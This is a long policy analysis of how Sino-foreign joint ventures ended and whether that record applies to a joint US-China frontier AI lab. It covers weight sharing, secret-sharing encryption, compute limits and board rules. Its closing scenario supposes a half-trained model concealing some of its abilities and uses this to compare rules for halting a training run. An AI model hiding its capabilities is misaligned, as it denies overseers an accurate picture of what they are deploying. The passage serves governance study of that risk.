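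Wu continued to resist, telling Yicai Global by email that the board had never met on the matter or passed such a resolution (*Battle for Control of Arm's China JV Rages On*). Arm China, still speaking for Wu, alleged flaws in the registration change, according to International Business Times' *Arm China Opposes Board's Move To Oust CEO*. *ARM China staff post open letter pledging loyalty to Allen Wu* (Clarke, 2022) describes an open letter against the change on the company's own website. Wahaha's employees had similarly backed Zong Qinghou, but unlike Zong, Wu depended on Arm's designs and had little to take elsewhere.

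Che wrote in the South China Morning Post that the dispute had ended with the "apparent help" of the Chinese government. The only help officials are known to have given was accepting the new registration, which settled the dispute. They did not explain why they acted in 2022 and not in 2020. The choice of Liu may have helped. Liu sat on Shenzhen's political advisory committee and was deputy dean of a Tsinghua University research institute in the city, so local officials could expect to work easily with someone they already knew.

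The owners had a strong case throughout, with a board vote and the support of the largest Chinese shareholder. They still depended on a local office to carry out their decision, as Danone would have depended on Chinese authorities to enforce the Stockholm award. A foreign owner in a dispute with its Chinese partner, rather than just a manager, could hardly count on the same help.

China has since made this blockade harder. Under the revised Company Law, the new legal representative signs the application to change the register, so the old one can no longer stop the change by refusing to sign. The two sides could still dispute whether the board's vote was valid. A foreign owner can also reduce the risk from the start by giving the seal and the post of legal representative to different people, and by requiring two people to approve any use of the seal.

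### Arm's rights after the dispute

Arm regained a reliable customer but did not regain control of Arm China. In its annual report for the year to March 2026, Arm says a company controlled by SoftBank owns about 48% of Arm China, HOPU about 35% and other Chinese parties about 17%. Arm has a 10% non-voting interest in the SoftBank company, which gives it an indirect 4.8% share of Arm China. Arm has no right to a seat on Arm China's board. One of its executives sits on the board as a SoftBank appointee, but SoftBank's appointees are in the minority.

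Arm's remaining power comes from its licence agreement with Arm China. The agreement has four main terms:

- Arm China has exclusive rights to license certain Arm designs in China.
- Arm China pays Arm according to figures that Arm China itself supplies, which Arm may audit.
- Arm China may not develop its own microprocessor cores.
- Arm China needs Arm's consent to develop products derived from Arm's designs.

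Arm reports that it has had trouble enforcing some of these rights, including its right to an audit, and that Arm China has paid late and provided inaccurate information. Arm believes the causes are resolved but cannot promise that they won't return. Arm China is barred from developing microprocessor cores, but it can develop other products that compete with Arm's.

Arm China holds important Arm designs and customer data on its own systems. Its contract requires it to protect them, but Arm says it cannot independently make sure that the protections are adequate.

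Wu and companies he controls have filed several lawsuits in China since April 2022 over Arm China's governance. Arm China has won every case decided so far in the trial courts, though some are under appeal. Arm warns that a defeat could lead to changes in management that weaken SoftBank's oversight.

American and British export controls limit this relationship without ending it. Arm needs a licence to supply its most powerful server designs, the Neoverse V series, to Chinese customers, so it offers them less powerful ones. It says these restrictions have not materially harmed its business, and its revenue from China grew by 17% in the year to March 2026. AMD had also supplied its partner only with technology that needed no licence, but it was then banned from supplying anything because the partner had military customers. Arm's position therefore depends partly on who owns Arm China and who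 its customers are, and Arm has little say over either.

### Designs, staff and licences

| | AMD and Hygon | Qualcomm and Huaxintong | Arm and Arm China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designs already delivered | Hygon kept the first Zen design and built on it | One server chip, with no successor from Qualcomm | Arm China still has Arm's designs and licenses them to customers |
| Trained staff | Hygon kept an engineering team | Lost their employer | The company kept operating under new managers |
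| Licence | No new technology after June 2019, but some royalties continued | No new designs to license | Continues, with exclusive rights in China |

Hygon shows that a ban can come too late to stop a partner from using what it has learned. A delivered design is not enough by itself, as Huaxintong shows, but Hygon also had engineers who stayed together and customers willing to buy the next version. An American ban in early 2016, before AMD had transferred anything, would probably have set Hygon back much more than the one in 2019 did.

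Arm has kept more influence than AMD because its Chinese customers still want its next designs. AMD had delivered its one design and collected nearly all of its fee, so it had little left to withhold. Arm could in principle stop supplying new technology if Arm China broke the agreement. But Arm China is Arm's largest customer and provided about 16% of its revenue in the year to March 2026, so withholding new technology would be expensive for Arm too.

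## How joint ventures ended and who kept what

Qualcomm's chip venture in Guizhou lasted just over three years, while Volkswagen and SAIC have been partners for more than forty. We need to know how long joint ventures usually last before blaming a venture's early end on the Chinese partner.

### How long joint ventures last

Joint ventures in general have a poor record. *When Competition Eclipses Cooperation*, a study of ventures in the electronics industry, calls their success "the exception rather than the rule". Ventures in the study were less likely to survive when their owners competed with each other outside the venture. Such competition is common in China, where SAIC and GAC, for example, sell their own cars alongside those of their ventures.

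*The impact of joint venture status on the longevity of Japanese stakes* looks at 355 stakes that Japanese companies held in American manufacturers. The companies were more likely to give up a stake in a joint venture than in a wholly owned subsidiary, but the difference came entirely from sales, not closures. A partner who already knows the business is a natural buyer, so some of these sales may have been easy exits from healthy companies.

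In *Explaining alternative termination modes of international joint ventures*, Konara, Stone and Mohr followed 459 ventures founded in China between 1985 and 2010. By the end of the study, 110 of them (24%) had ended. The foreign owner had given up its stake in 62 and bought out its partner in 48.

| Age of the venture when it ended | Foreign owner left | Foreign owner bought out its partner |
|---|---|---|
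| 1–4 years | 34 | 9 |
| 5–8 years | 13 | 20 |
| 9–12 years | 9 | 13 |
| 13–17 years | 6 | 6 |

Foreign owners who left tended to leave early. Buyouts came later, perhaps because a company needs several years to learn whether a business is worth owning alone. Allowing for ventures that were still young when the study ended, we estimate that about 12% ended within five years and about 20% within ten.

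The true rate was probably higher. Konara and colleagues left out 61 ventures whose end dates were already in their main database, and adding them all back would raise the share that ended from 24% to about a third. They also relied on news reports to track what happened to each venture, so they could easily have missed a small one that closed quietly. They excluded industries where China restricted foreign ownership, which leaves out most carmakers. The study therefore provides no good evidence that Sino-foreign ventures end sooner than others, but it doesn't rule that out either.

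A joint venture can end without having failed. Cui (2006) argues in *Joint Venture Termination* that owners may end a venture because their strategy or the market has changed. Nokia's purchase of Huaxin's shares would count as a termination in Konara's data, even though the company kept operating.

### The ways out

When a venture reaches the end of its term, its owners must extend it or wind it up. They can also agree to close it early. In a buyout or a sale to a third party, only the shares change hands, and the company keeps its factory, staff and debts. If the company can't pay its debts and enters bankruptcy, a court appoints an administrator, and the owners normally get nothing until the creditors are paid in full.

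| Way out | Plant and staff | Brand and licences | Data | Debts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry or agreed closure | The company sells the plant and pays off the staff | Usually end with the company | The owners have to agree who keeps the records | The company pays them first, and the owners share what is left |
| Buyout by one owner | Stay with the company | The buyer may need a new licence from the owner who left | Stay with the company, so the owner who left loses access | Stay with the company |
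| Sale to a third party | Stay with the company | The original licensor may refuse to license the newcomer | Pass into the newcomer's control | Stay with the company |
| Bankruptcy | The administrator tries to sell the plant, and staff claim unpaid wages | Trademarks stay with whichever owner licensed them | The administrator takes charge of them | Creditors share whatever the assets bring in |

The contract can change much of this, especially for licences and data. A foreign owner that wants copies of technical or customer records should arrange for them at the start, because China's data laws may restrict what it can send abroad later.

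Most of the exits covered so far were buyouts, including Danone's sale to its Chinese partners. American sanctions cut off AMD's help to its Chinese ventures but did not close them.

Sales to outsiders seem to be less common among carmakers. In 2019 an employee of Changan PSA, a venture between the state-owned carmaker Changan and Peugeot's parent company, told Yicai Global that the property developer Baoneng would buy the whole venture. Each owner had lost nearly 2.5 billion yuan on it, and it had sold only 2,000 cars in nine months. Baoneng probably wanted a working factory more than the French brand.

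### Exits for one franc or one yuan

Peugeot had been making cars in Guangzhou since the mid-1980s, using designs that were already old in France. By early 1996, perhaps 8,000 unsold cars sat in the fields around the factory, according to *The Big Read* (Breevoort 2023), a history of GAC. The venture owed Peugeot about 500 million yuan for parts and the city of Guangzhou several times that in loans. The venture proposed bankruptcy, but both Peugeot and the city opposed it.

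The State Planning Commission then suggested that the city buy Peugeot's share for one franc. It also threatened to scrutinize Peugeot's more successful venture, Dongfeng Citroën. A dispute in one Chinese venture can therefore put a foreign company's other venture there at risk. Peugeot gave in and sold for one franc in 1997, but it also received an undisclosed sum for the debt.

The city kept the factory and its workers and found a new partner, Honda. *Guangzhou Honda Automobile Co., Ltd*, by Hinata, Zeng and Lasserre, describes the equipment as 20 years old and the 1,600 employees as exasperated. According to Honda's own history, some of the machines did not work and others were unlike anything in its other plants. Honda retrained the staff, partly by sending them to a motorcycle factory it already ran in the city. The first Accord came off the line in March 1999, and by 2005 annual sales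 had reached 114,000 cars.

Honda succeeded in the same city, with the same buildings and many of the same workers, which suggests that Peugeot's main problem was its cars rather than its partner. Honda did have some advantages, since it owned a full half of the new venture and the imported Accord was already popular.

Suzuki's exit was simpler. *Chang'an Picks Up 100% Stake in Suzuki JV* (Liao, 2018) reports that Suzuki agreed in September 2018 to sell its half of Changan Suzuki to Changan for one yuan. The venture dated from 1993 and had done well with small cars, but Chinese buyers now wanted larger ones. The president Suzuki had appointed resigned, and Changan kept the company and the right to make Suzuki cars under licence, so the brand outlasted the partnership. According to Just Auto, Suzuki said the sale would have almost no effect on its results for the year.

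Mitsubishi left its joint venture with GAC in much the same way in October 2023. It stopped making cars in China. GAC took over the whole venture and gave the Changsha factory to Aion, its electric-car brand.

A company's shares can sell for one yuan even when its factory is valuable, because the buyer takes on its debts along with the plant. If the plant is worth 2 billion yuan and the debts are 2 billion, the shares are worth nothing. The foreign owner gets a quick exit without having to pay for redundancies and a long closure.

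### A bankruptcy and a write-down

The Jeep venture of Stellantis and GAC went into bankruptcy in late 2022, and nobody took it over. It had liabilities of more than 8.1 billion yuan (about $1.1 billion) and assets worth an estimated 1.9 billion, according to Italpassion, an Italian car website. Even if the assets had sold for that much, creditors would have got back less than a quarter of what they claimed. If the court had accepted only the 4 billion yuan of undisputed debts, creditors would have got back a little under half of that amount.

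The company's land, equipment and two factories failed to sell at five auctions because converting the plants to electric cars would have cost too much. The court then declared the company liquidated. Stellantis kept the Jeep brand and had already written off its stake, so much of the remaining loss fell on suppliers and other creditors.

General Motors took a much bigger loss than Stellantis but stayed in China. Its 2024 restructuring there cost about $5 billion, of which $2.7 billion went on cutting capacity and improving the range of models, according to MarkLines' *GM begins turnaround plan in China as SAIC-GM contract approaches expiration*. Most of the rest was a write-down, meaning General Motors lowered the value of its Chinese business in its accounts. No money changed hands and SAIC gained no shares.

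If the partners had let their contract expire in June 2027, they would have had to negotiate a buyout or sell factories in a country that already had too many. Under the renewed contract, the venture will sell only Buicks and Cadillacs in China and launch at least 30 new energy vehicles by 2030, Just Auto reports.

### The loss of the Chinese market

Most of the recent exits happened because car joint ventures had more factory capacity than they could use. Less than ten years ago, joint venture brands had 60 to 70% of the Chinese car market, but by 2025 their share had fallen to about 30%, according to Gasgoo. Buyers in China bought 30.1 million passenger cars that year. At their old share, the ventures would have sold 18 to 21 million, the number they had built their factories for, but they sold about 9 million.

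Gasgoo expects foreign brands' share of China's car market to keep falling, to about 20% by 2030. Joint ventures are trying to use their idle factories to build cars for export. In October 2026, joint venture and luxury brands exported 118,000 cars from China, 28% more than a year earlier.

The shrinking market explains the departures of Stellantis and Mitsubishi and the losses at General Motors fairly well, but it does not explain Peugeot's exit in 1997, when Volkswagen was selling plenty of cars in China. Suzuki left near the beginning of the decline, mainly because of the size of its cars. Volkswagen, Honda and General Motors all renewed their joint ventures while their sales were falling, so a shrinking market makes an exit more likely but not inevitable.

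### How Nexperia split in two

Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips for cars and electronics, belongs to Wingtech, a Shanghai-listed company controlled by its founder, Zhang Xuezheng, so it is not a joint venture. But it is a rare case in which a political dispute split a single working production system between a Western and a Chinese side.

On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister took special powers over Nexperia under a law last used in 1952. The Government of the Netherlands' *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) accuses Zhang, who was also Nexperia's chief executive, of improperly moving money, technology and knowledge to a foreign entity. Wingtech denies wrongdoing. Some of Nexperia's board members separately went to an Amsterdam court, which suspended Zhang and placed all but one of the company's shares with a trustee.

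China then restricted exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants. The minister suspended the order in November after talks with Beijing, but the court's measures stayed in force and the company remained split.

Nexperia made wafers, silicon discs that hold many chips, in Hamburg and Manchester. It sent most of them to China for cutting, packaging and testing. The plant in Dongguan alone had handled about 70% of the company's shipments, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*. After the split, the Chinese side had the packaging plants but no wafers from Europe, and the Dutch side had much less capacity to package the wafers it made.

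Each side began replacing what it had lost. The Dutch side added capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines and hired outside manufacturers. The Chinese side found local suppliers who could make its chips on larger, 12-inch wafers. *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-owned China Daily, reports its top executive's claim in August 2026 that it had reached mass production less than 11 months after the cut-off. Yicai Global reports only early production runs in July and August. Both accounts rely on the Chinese side's managers, but they agree that it needed about a year, which is quick for a company that had lost its only source of wafers.

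The separation was expensive for both companies. Nexperia recorded one-off losses of $1.18 billion for 2025 after losing control of five Chinese subsidiaries, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026). Wingtech's revenue fell by 94% in the first half of 2026, according to Global Times' *China's Wingtech posts H1 loss amid Dutch restrictions on Nexperia* (2026). Part of that fall is probably because Wingtech could no longer count some businesses' sales as its own.

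Evertiq's *Nexperia says requests for China financial data met no substantive response* (2026) reports that Nexperia gave Wingtech and its auditor extensive information for their accounts, but got no substantive answer to its own questions about the Chinese subsidiaries' finances. An owner that relies on its partner's records may lose access to them when it needs them most.

The two sides are still fighting in court, and as in Danone's case, Chinese and European rulings conflict. In August 2026 a court in Dongguan froze 2.14 billion yuan of Nexperia's assets. According to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026), the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech on 11 November to drop parts of a lawsuit in China and stop obstructing Nexperia's business, or face fines of up to €300 million in total. Wingtech says the ruling has no legal effect in China. Nexperia is also claiming $2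 billion from Wingtech and others for building a rival supply chain.

Wingtech says the court-appointed officials want to make the split permanent, with Wingtech keeping the Chinese companies and new investors controlling the rest. The officials deny trying to divide the company. Nexperia's interim chief executive, Stefan Tilger, said in November 2026 that the two halves could still reunite, and that Wingtech should receive compensation if they do not (TechNode's *Nexperia interim CEO says chipmaker could still reunite with China operations* (2026)).

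After Nexperia split, each half needed about a year to recover because it had lost a stage of production. If an AI laboratory split, by contrast, each side could leave with a complete copy of the model weights.

### Know-how

Owners can sell a factory, take back a brand or end a licence, but they can't take back what their partner's engineers have learned. Even if a contract forbids a former partner to use certain designs and a court orders it to return the drawings, its engineers will still know why an earlier version failed. Nexperia's Chinese side had its own research centre and staff who knew the products, which must have made it much easier to move the products to a new kind of wafer.

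*How long will the marriage of Sino-Foreign JVs in China last?* argues that partners who form a venture to learn from each other stay together only until each has learned what it lacked. Foreign owners mostly lack knowledge of the local market, so the argument fits Toyota, which built its Lexus factory alone after decades of working with Chinese partners. It fits Volkswagen less well, because its partner SAIC had learned to make its own cars by 2006 and has still renewed the partnership since.

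Know-how can lose value, even though nobody can return it. Dongfeng, a state-owned carmaker, has made petrol engines with Honda since 1998, and its engineers presumably know a great deal about them. Carscoops reports that Dongfeng has put its half of the engine company up for sale, with 827 workers and 3.3 billion yuan of debt, because Chinese drivers are switching to electric cars.

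## Whether the record applies to a joint frontier AI project

There are several reasons to doubt that we can learn much from car factories and power plants about a joint AI project, meaning a frontier AI developer that Western and Chinese parties own or run together. One is that an AI model can be out of date within a year, while petrol-engine know-how took decades to lose its value. How much we can learn also depends on which project is meant, because the main proposals give China very different roles.

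### The proposals

Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, and Peter Salib, a law professor, argue that an AI race is dangerous because the country that falls behind might attack before its rival's AI becomes unbeatable, and both countries would have reason to skimp on safety. They doubt that the two countries could agree to hold back, as the United States and Russia did with nuclear missiles, because AI also promises cures and economic growth that neither would give up. But a finished model is a file, so the leading country could share it for free. However, a government could hand over its second-best model and keep the best one secret.

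They therefore want to merge a top American lab and a top Chinese lab, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, into the best lab in the world. Both governments would put their AI investment into it, so each would know it had the best model. The lab would train one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version. The countries would also split inference compute (the computing power that runs a finished model) roughly equally, since the best model is of little use to a country that can run only a few copies.

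The philosopher William MacAskill prefers a project modelled on Intelsat, the satellite organisation that the United States and its partners founded in 1964. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out the plan, which has nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The plan leaves out China on the assumption that the United States would not accept it as a founder. China could join later by buying some of the 23% of the equity set aside for other investors.

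The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to decide most questions. Major decisions, such as deploying a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Since the founders would together hold 67%, China could not block anything they all supported, even if it bought the whole 23%. Much like Brilliance in the BMW venture, it would have a share of the profits but no veto.

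In Nick Bostrom's open global investment model (2025), private companies rather than a new international lab would develop advanced AI under government rules, and investors around the world could buy the companies' shares. Chinese shareholders could then profit from a Western lab without working in it or receiving its models, so most of the record on technology transfer would not apply.

| Proposal | China's place | Who gets the model |
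|---|---|---|
| Merged US-Chinese lab | Partner, with about half of the inference compute | Both countries, in separate versions |
| Intelsat-style project | Possible minority investor | Each founder holds an encrypted part |
| Open global investment | Its investors could buy shares, if governments allowed it | The companies that develop it |

Only the merged lab closely resembles a joint venture with a state-linked partner, so this section focuses mainly on it. Haydn Belfield, an AI policy researcher, considers a US-China project neither feasible nor desirable. Feasibility is easier to judge because both governments made several relevant decisions in 2026.

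### The talks between Trump and Xi

At a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They also created a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November to discuss AI's risks and benefits. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

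Trump ruled out anything closer on 26 September, after the White House published the summit's results. "I would rather not integrate because we're leading by a lot," he told reporters, according to Reuters' *Trump says he does not want to 'integrate' with China on AI* (2026). He also thought China's aim in the talks was to stop American progress.

Before the next meeting, in Shenzhen, Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said that the dialogue would include sharing methods for testing AI (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Afterwards, he reported an understanding between Trump and Xi that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military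 AI* that neither side has explained how this will work. Neither government seems to have announced any result from the dialogue itself.

In the same week, the Commerce Department tightened its limits on advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. The best chip China could buy under licence was still the H200, from Nvidia's second tier. The equal split of inference compute that Goldstein and Salib propose would require Washington to reverse this policy.

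None of this rules out a joint lab later. Forethought argues that such projects are worth designing in advance in case some event suddenly changes political opinion, which seems sensible. But so far the governments have agreed to warn each other about accidents, which requires far less trust than owning a lab together.

### TikTok's American joint venture

The nearest existing case in software is TikTok. A 2024 American law required ByteDance, the app's privately founded Chinese owner, to sell its US business or see the app banned. ByteDance and its new partners closed a joint venture deal on 22 January 2026, according to Caixin Global (2026). The American software company Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX each hold 15%. Outlook Business reports that the new investors hold 50% in total, affiliates of ByteDance's existing investors hold 30.1%, and ByteDance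 holds 19.9%. The law treats an app as foreign-controlled once a Chinese owner has 20%, so ByteDance kept almost the largest stake allowed.

The most valuable part of TikTok is the algorithm that chooses which videos people see. The venture is responsible for the algorithm's security, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025), and Oracle keeps it in an American data centre. But the venture can have that responsibility without owning the algorithm, and at trade talks in Madrid in September 2025, Chinese officials spoke of licensing it rather than selling it. The United States may find it hard to reconcile a continuing licence with the 2024 law, which forbids the new business from cooperating with ByteDance to operate the algorithm.

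China also had to agree, because it has required a licence to export this kind of technology since 2020. After later talks it promised to "properly resolve" the TikTok question, in a statement translated by Tracking People's Daily. The Chinese government then approved the deal, according to Techdirt's *TikTok Deal Done And It's Somehow The Shittiest Possible Outcome* (2025), though it does not seem to have published an export licence. If ByteDance still owns the algorithm, China could probably use its export rules to influence an American company in which no Chinese owner holds as much as a fifth of the shares.

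ByteDance's earlier plan, Project Texas, would have stored American data in the United States, set up an independent board and let US officials examine its code. Fortune (2026) reports that the new venture largely follows that plan, with ownership as the main difference. Congress was not satisfied with inspections and an independent board while the owner was Chinese. A joint AI lab would need similar safeguards for technology with much greater military value, and its Chinese owner would presumably want far more than 19.9%. But the lab would also have an American owner involved from the start, whereas Project Texas left ByteDance with all of TikTok.

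By July 2026, US government lawyers had concluded that federal officials could use TikTok again because ByteDance no longer owned it. Techdirt's *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* (2026) mocks that reading. Chinese officials, by contrast, seem to have regarded Nokia's Shanghai venture as foreign even though a Chinese state company owned nearly half of it. A joint lab's nationality would be just as open to argument, and each government might decide that the lab belonged to the other.

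### Meta's purchase of Manus

China has also stopped a deal that both companies wanted. Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents, moved to Singapore in June 2025, and the American company Meta bought it that December for about $2 billion. On 27 April 2026, China's planning agency ordered the parties to undo the deal, according to Trivium China's *China blocks Meta’s Manus acquisition using foreign investment security review*. The agency acted under security review rules for foreign investment that have been in force since 2021. Zhou (2026), a lawyer, writes in *The Meta-Manus deal* that this was probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign purchase in Chinese AI.

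Meta cut Manus off from its data and told its staff to stop using the product, while Manus's founders tried to raise $1 billion to buy the company back (Stan, 2026, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*). In August, Manus said it would operate independently again (China Daily, 2026, *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through*). The companies could separate their systems and return the shares, but they could not undo what Meta's engineers had learned from working alongside Manus for months.

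Beijing would probably treat a project it had helped to found more favorably than an American takeover. But the order's reach should worry a Western partner, because China claimed the right to decide who could own Manus even after the company had moved to Singapore. Moving a joint lab to a neutral country might therefore protect it less than its founders hoped.

### A gap of months

When the older ventures began, the Western partner had far better technology. Volkswagen brought Shanghai a car that China could not have designed in 1984, in exchange for market access. Most estimates put the gap between the best American and Chinese AI models at months, so an American lab would have less to teach its partner than Volkswagen did. Better comparisons might be Volkswagen's recent work with XPeng or Audi's with SAIC, in which the Chinese company taught as well as learned.

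However, a few months could matter much more in AI than in petrol engines. If AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors, a small lead might grow quickly. The gap in chips is also wider. Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind" in making its own. In a merged lab, the United States would in effect supply its partner with scarce chips, which looks rather like the old technology-for-market bargain with chips in place of engines. The early car ventures may therefore be a fair guide to sharing hardware, though a poor one to sharing models.

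### Weights that copy at once

Foreign owners in the older ventures, such as carmakers, most commonly protected their know-how by releasing it in stages. A lab cannot protect a single model this way, because it has to hand over the weights all at once. This looks like the largest difference between those ventures and a joint AI project.

Goldstein and Salib have a good reply, which is that both countries are supposed to have the model. They even describe leaks of ideas between the two groups of researchers as "a feature". Spillover hurt foreign carmakers because it created competitors, but it would be part of the merged lab's purpose. Some of the most worrying evidence from the older ventures would then count in the project's favour. Joint ventures moved know-how to Chinese firms even when foreign owners tried to limit it, so a lab designed to share know-how should transfer it more easily.

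A stolen copy of a model may also be less useful than it seems. Qualcomm's venture in Guizhou had a chip design and still closed. A country with last year's weights but no team to improve them would soon fall behind. The joint lab would keep producing new models, and the risk of losing access to the next one could keep partners to the agreement, much as Arm's next designs give it some influence in China. The lab would lose this leverage once one partner had a model good enough to build its successor without the lab.

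The Intelsat-style project, by contrast, tries to stop any one member from having the whole model. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, which includes a draft treaty, mentions a technique called Shamir's secret sharing. In the simplest case, with two owners, the lab encrypts the weights with a key, which is a number, and draws a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at that number. It then gives each owner a different point elsewhere on the line. Infinitely many lines pass through a single point, so one owner alone learns nothing about the key. With both points, the owners can draw the line and read off the key. To let six of nine members unlock the weights together, the lab would use a curve that takes six points to determine.

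The scheme protects weights in storage, but a computer normally needs them in usable form to train or run the model, and whoever controls that computer may be able to copy them. The scheme is also incompatible with Goldstein and Salib's two national versions, because each country would need a complete model to run its own.

### Partners who chose each other

Some of the ill feeling in past joint ventures may have come from the ownership caps that forced foreign carmakers to take partners. Two governments that freely founded a lab might therefore cooperate better. The study of Chinese manufacturing by Jiang and colleagues offers some support, since spillovers grew after China dropped many of its joint venture requirements.

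But OpenAI and DeepSeek would be merging because Washington and Beijing wanted it, and their researchers might feel much as Volkswagen's engineers did about SAIC, or worse. Under Goldstein and Salib's proposal, the joint lab would offer the highest pay and the best computing resources, which would help, but a researcher who disliked the arrangement could still leave for a lab with no foreign partner. If enough of the best people left, the joint lab would stop being the best in the world.

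### Profit and military advantage

Two owners of a car company can divide its profit, and both gain when it grows, but one country's gain in military advantage is the other's loss. Goldstein and Salib consider this the strongest argument for a joint lab, which would guarantee both countries equality and spare them the risk of defeat.

Whether a government prefers equality depends on its chance of winning the race, p, and on what it stands to lose. If winning is worth W, equality E and losing L, a government that cares only about its average result should join when

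p < (E − L) ÷ (W − L)

Suppose a government values winning at 100, equality at 60 and losing at 0. It should join only if it puts its chance of winning below 60%. If losing would be a catastrophe, valued at −300, the threshold rises to 90% (360 ÷ 400). Two governments that each put their own chance at 70% would both refuse in the first case and join in the second, although their estimates can't both be right.

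These numbers are invented, but they help show where the two sides disagree. Trump's refusal makes sense for a leader who is confident of staying ahead and does not think coming second would be a disaster. Goldstein and Salib think it might be one. They add that a race could end with neither country in control of its AI, which would make racing less valuable to both.

The aviation ventures are less relevant than they first appear. Western governments wanted to keep AVIC from diverting civil technology to warplanes, whereas in a merged lab each government would expect the other to use the model for defence. Inspectors would need to check that both sides had similar models and amounts of computing power, rather than look for military use. Checking this is still difficult, but it does not require judging what a machine part is for.

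### A short race

Volkswagen and SAIC renew their contract so early that neither has to plan for its last year. In an AI race, however, each side may believe that one model will decide the outcome. Once that model is close to being built, future cooperation has little value, and a partner that expects the other to cheat at the end has a reason to cheat first.

The race may not have such a clear finish. If AI keeps improving for decades and no model brings permanent superiority, the two countries could deal with each other many times. The relevant measure is also the number of dealings rather than the number of years. A lab that produced a new model every two months would give its owners six chances a year to reward or punish each other, more than a carmaker's owners get from launching a new platform every few years.

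But the pace also makes each exchange matter more. If both partners saw a 20% chance that the next model would be decisive, each would have to discount all later cooperation by a fifth for that reason alone. In Kuang and colleagues' model, such a discount lowers the share of its know-how that a firm will ever teach. A joint lab would probably work best in its early years, when the decisive model still seemed far off, and become less stable as its models improved.

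### Disputes without a court

Danone at least had arbitrators who could rule that its partner had broken the contract. Two governments running a lab would have no court with power over both. They could name arbitrators in a treaty, but either government could ignore their ruling.

Danone won its arbitration and still had to sell, so having no court to appeal to may matter less for a joint lab than it seems. Foreign owners that kept some influence usually controlled something their partner needed, such as gearboxes, chip designs or nuclear expertise. Governments have even stronger leverage of this kind. If China copied the joint lab's research for a secret project, the United States could cut off chips, and China could restrict rare earths in return. But governments also use this leverage in unrelated disputes. In 2025 the United States stopped exports of airliner engines to COMAC in a dispute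 over rare earths, and a joint lab could lose its chips in a trade dispute over soybeans, for example.

### What would count as a parallel business

Zong Qinghou's parallel companies sold the same drinks under the same name as Danone's venture, so it was fairly clear what was wrong with them. A joint AI lab's owners would have to decide what to forbid. They might bar partners from supporting any rival lab, only a rival that uses the joint lab's research, or only a rival that is secretly better than the joint lab.

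Goldstein and Salib's plan can work even if the lab has ordinary competitors, and it would have many in both countries. The plan fails only if one country has a better model that the other doesn't know about. A joint venture may even make that less likely. According to Howell, Chinese carmakers neglected their own cars to protect their profits from joint ventures. That was bad for Chinese industrial policy, but a similar effect would be welcome in a joint lab, because a government that relied on the lab would have less reason to build a rival.

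The draft treaty in Forethought's proposal is stricter. Members would need approval for any training run above 10²⁷ operations, and would accept checks that their own models could not do much AI research by themselves. Satellites, chip sales records and electricity meters should reveal a run that large. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second in theory, and perhaps 40% of that in practice. At that rate, a run of 10²⁷ operations would keep roughly 290,000 chips busy for 100 days. With cooling, they would draw around 400 megawatts, almost a quarter of the output of one Taishan reactor.

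The joint lab would make an openly superior rival less likely, but it would also weaken this check by giving each partner a complete model. A partner might then improve that model in secret with a small part of the computing power needed to start again. At 1% of the treaty's limit, the work would take about 2,900 chips for 100 days, and those chips would fit inside an ordinary commercial data centre.

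Danone grew suspicious when its joint venture's figures looked wrong, but financial records would be less help in detecting a secret military model, which would generate no sales. Better signs would be senior researchers who leave and stop publishing, chips that the owners cannot account for, or a partner that no longer seems eager for the lab's next model. Each could have an innocent explanation, and a partner that overreacted to them could wreck the project without cause. At Taishan, a whistleblower and a routine permit request revealed facts that the owners had not volunteered, so legal protection for employees who report a hidden project might help as much as another audit.

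### A board that splits over a training run

Suppose the two owners of a joint lab each appoint four of its eight directors. The board unanimously approves a twelve-week training run. After six weeks, tests suggest that the half-trained model is concealing some of its abilities. The American directors want to halt the run and the Chinese directors want to finish it, though it could as easily be the other way round.

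If the lab followed China's Company Law, a resolution would need votes from more than half of all directors, in this case five. The motion to halt gets four votes and fails, so the approved plan stays in force. Under the contract, the dispute goes to the heads of the two parent organisations for 30 days and then to a mediator for another 30. The run has only 42 days left, so the lab finishes the model before those 60 days are up.

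Now suppose the directors, their opinions and the evidence are the same as before, but the charter lets the board approve only two weeks of training at a time. The computers stop unless the board approves the next two weeks. After six weeks, the motion to continue gets four votes and fails, so the run stops.

The second rule is safer but also stops more harmless runs. Suppose each owner, judging independently, would object to 70% of dangerous runs and 10% of harmless ones.

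| If the board splits | Dangerous runs stopped | Safe runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Training continues | 49% | 1% |
| Training stops | 91% | 19% |

When training continues by default, a dangerous run stops only if both owners object, which happens 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7). When training stops by default, one objection is enough, so a dangerous run continues only if both owners miss the danger, which happens 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). In practice both owners would see the same test results and make some of the same mistakes, which would bring the two rules' results closer together. But if one owner never objected, the first rule would stop no dangerous runs, while the second would still stop 70%.

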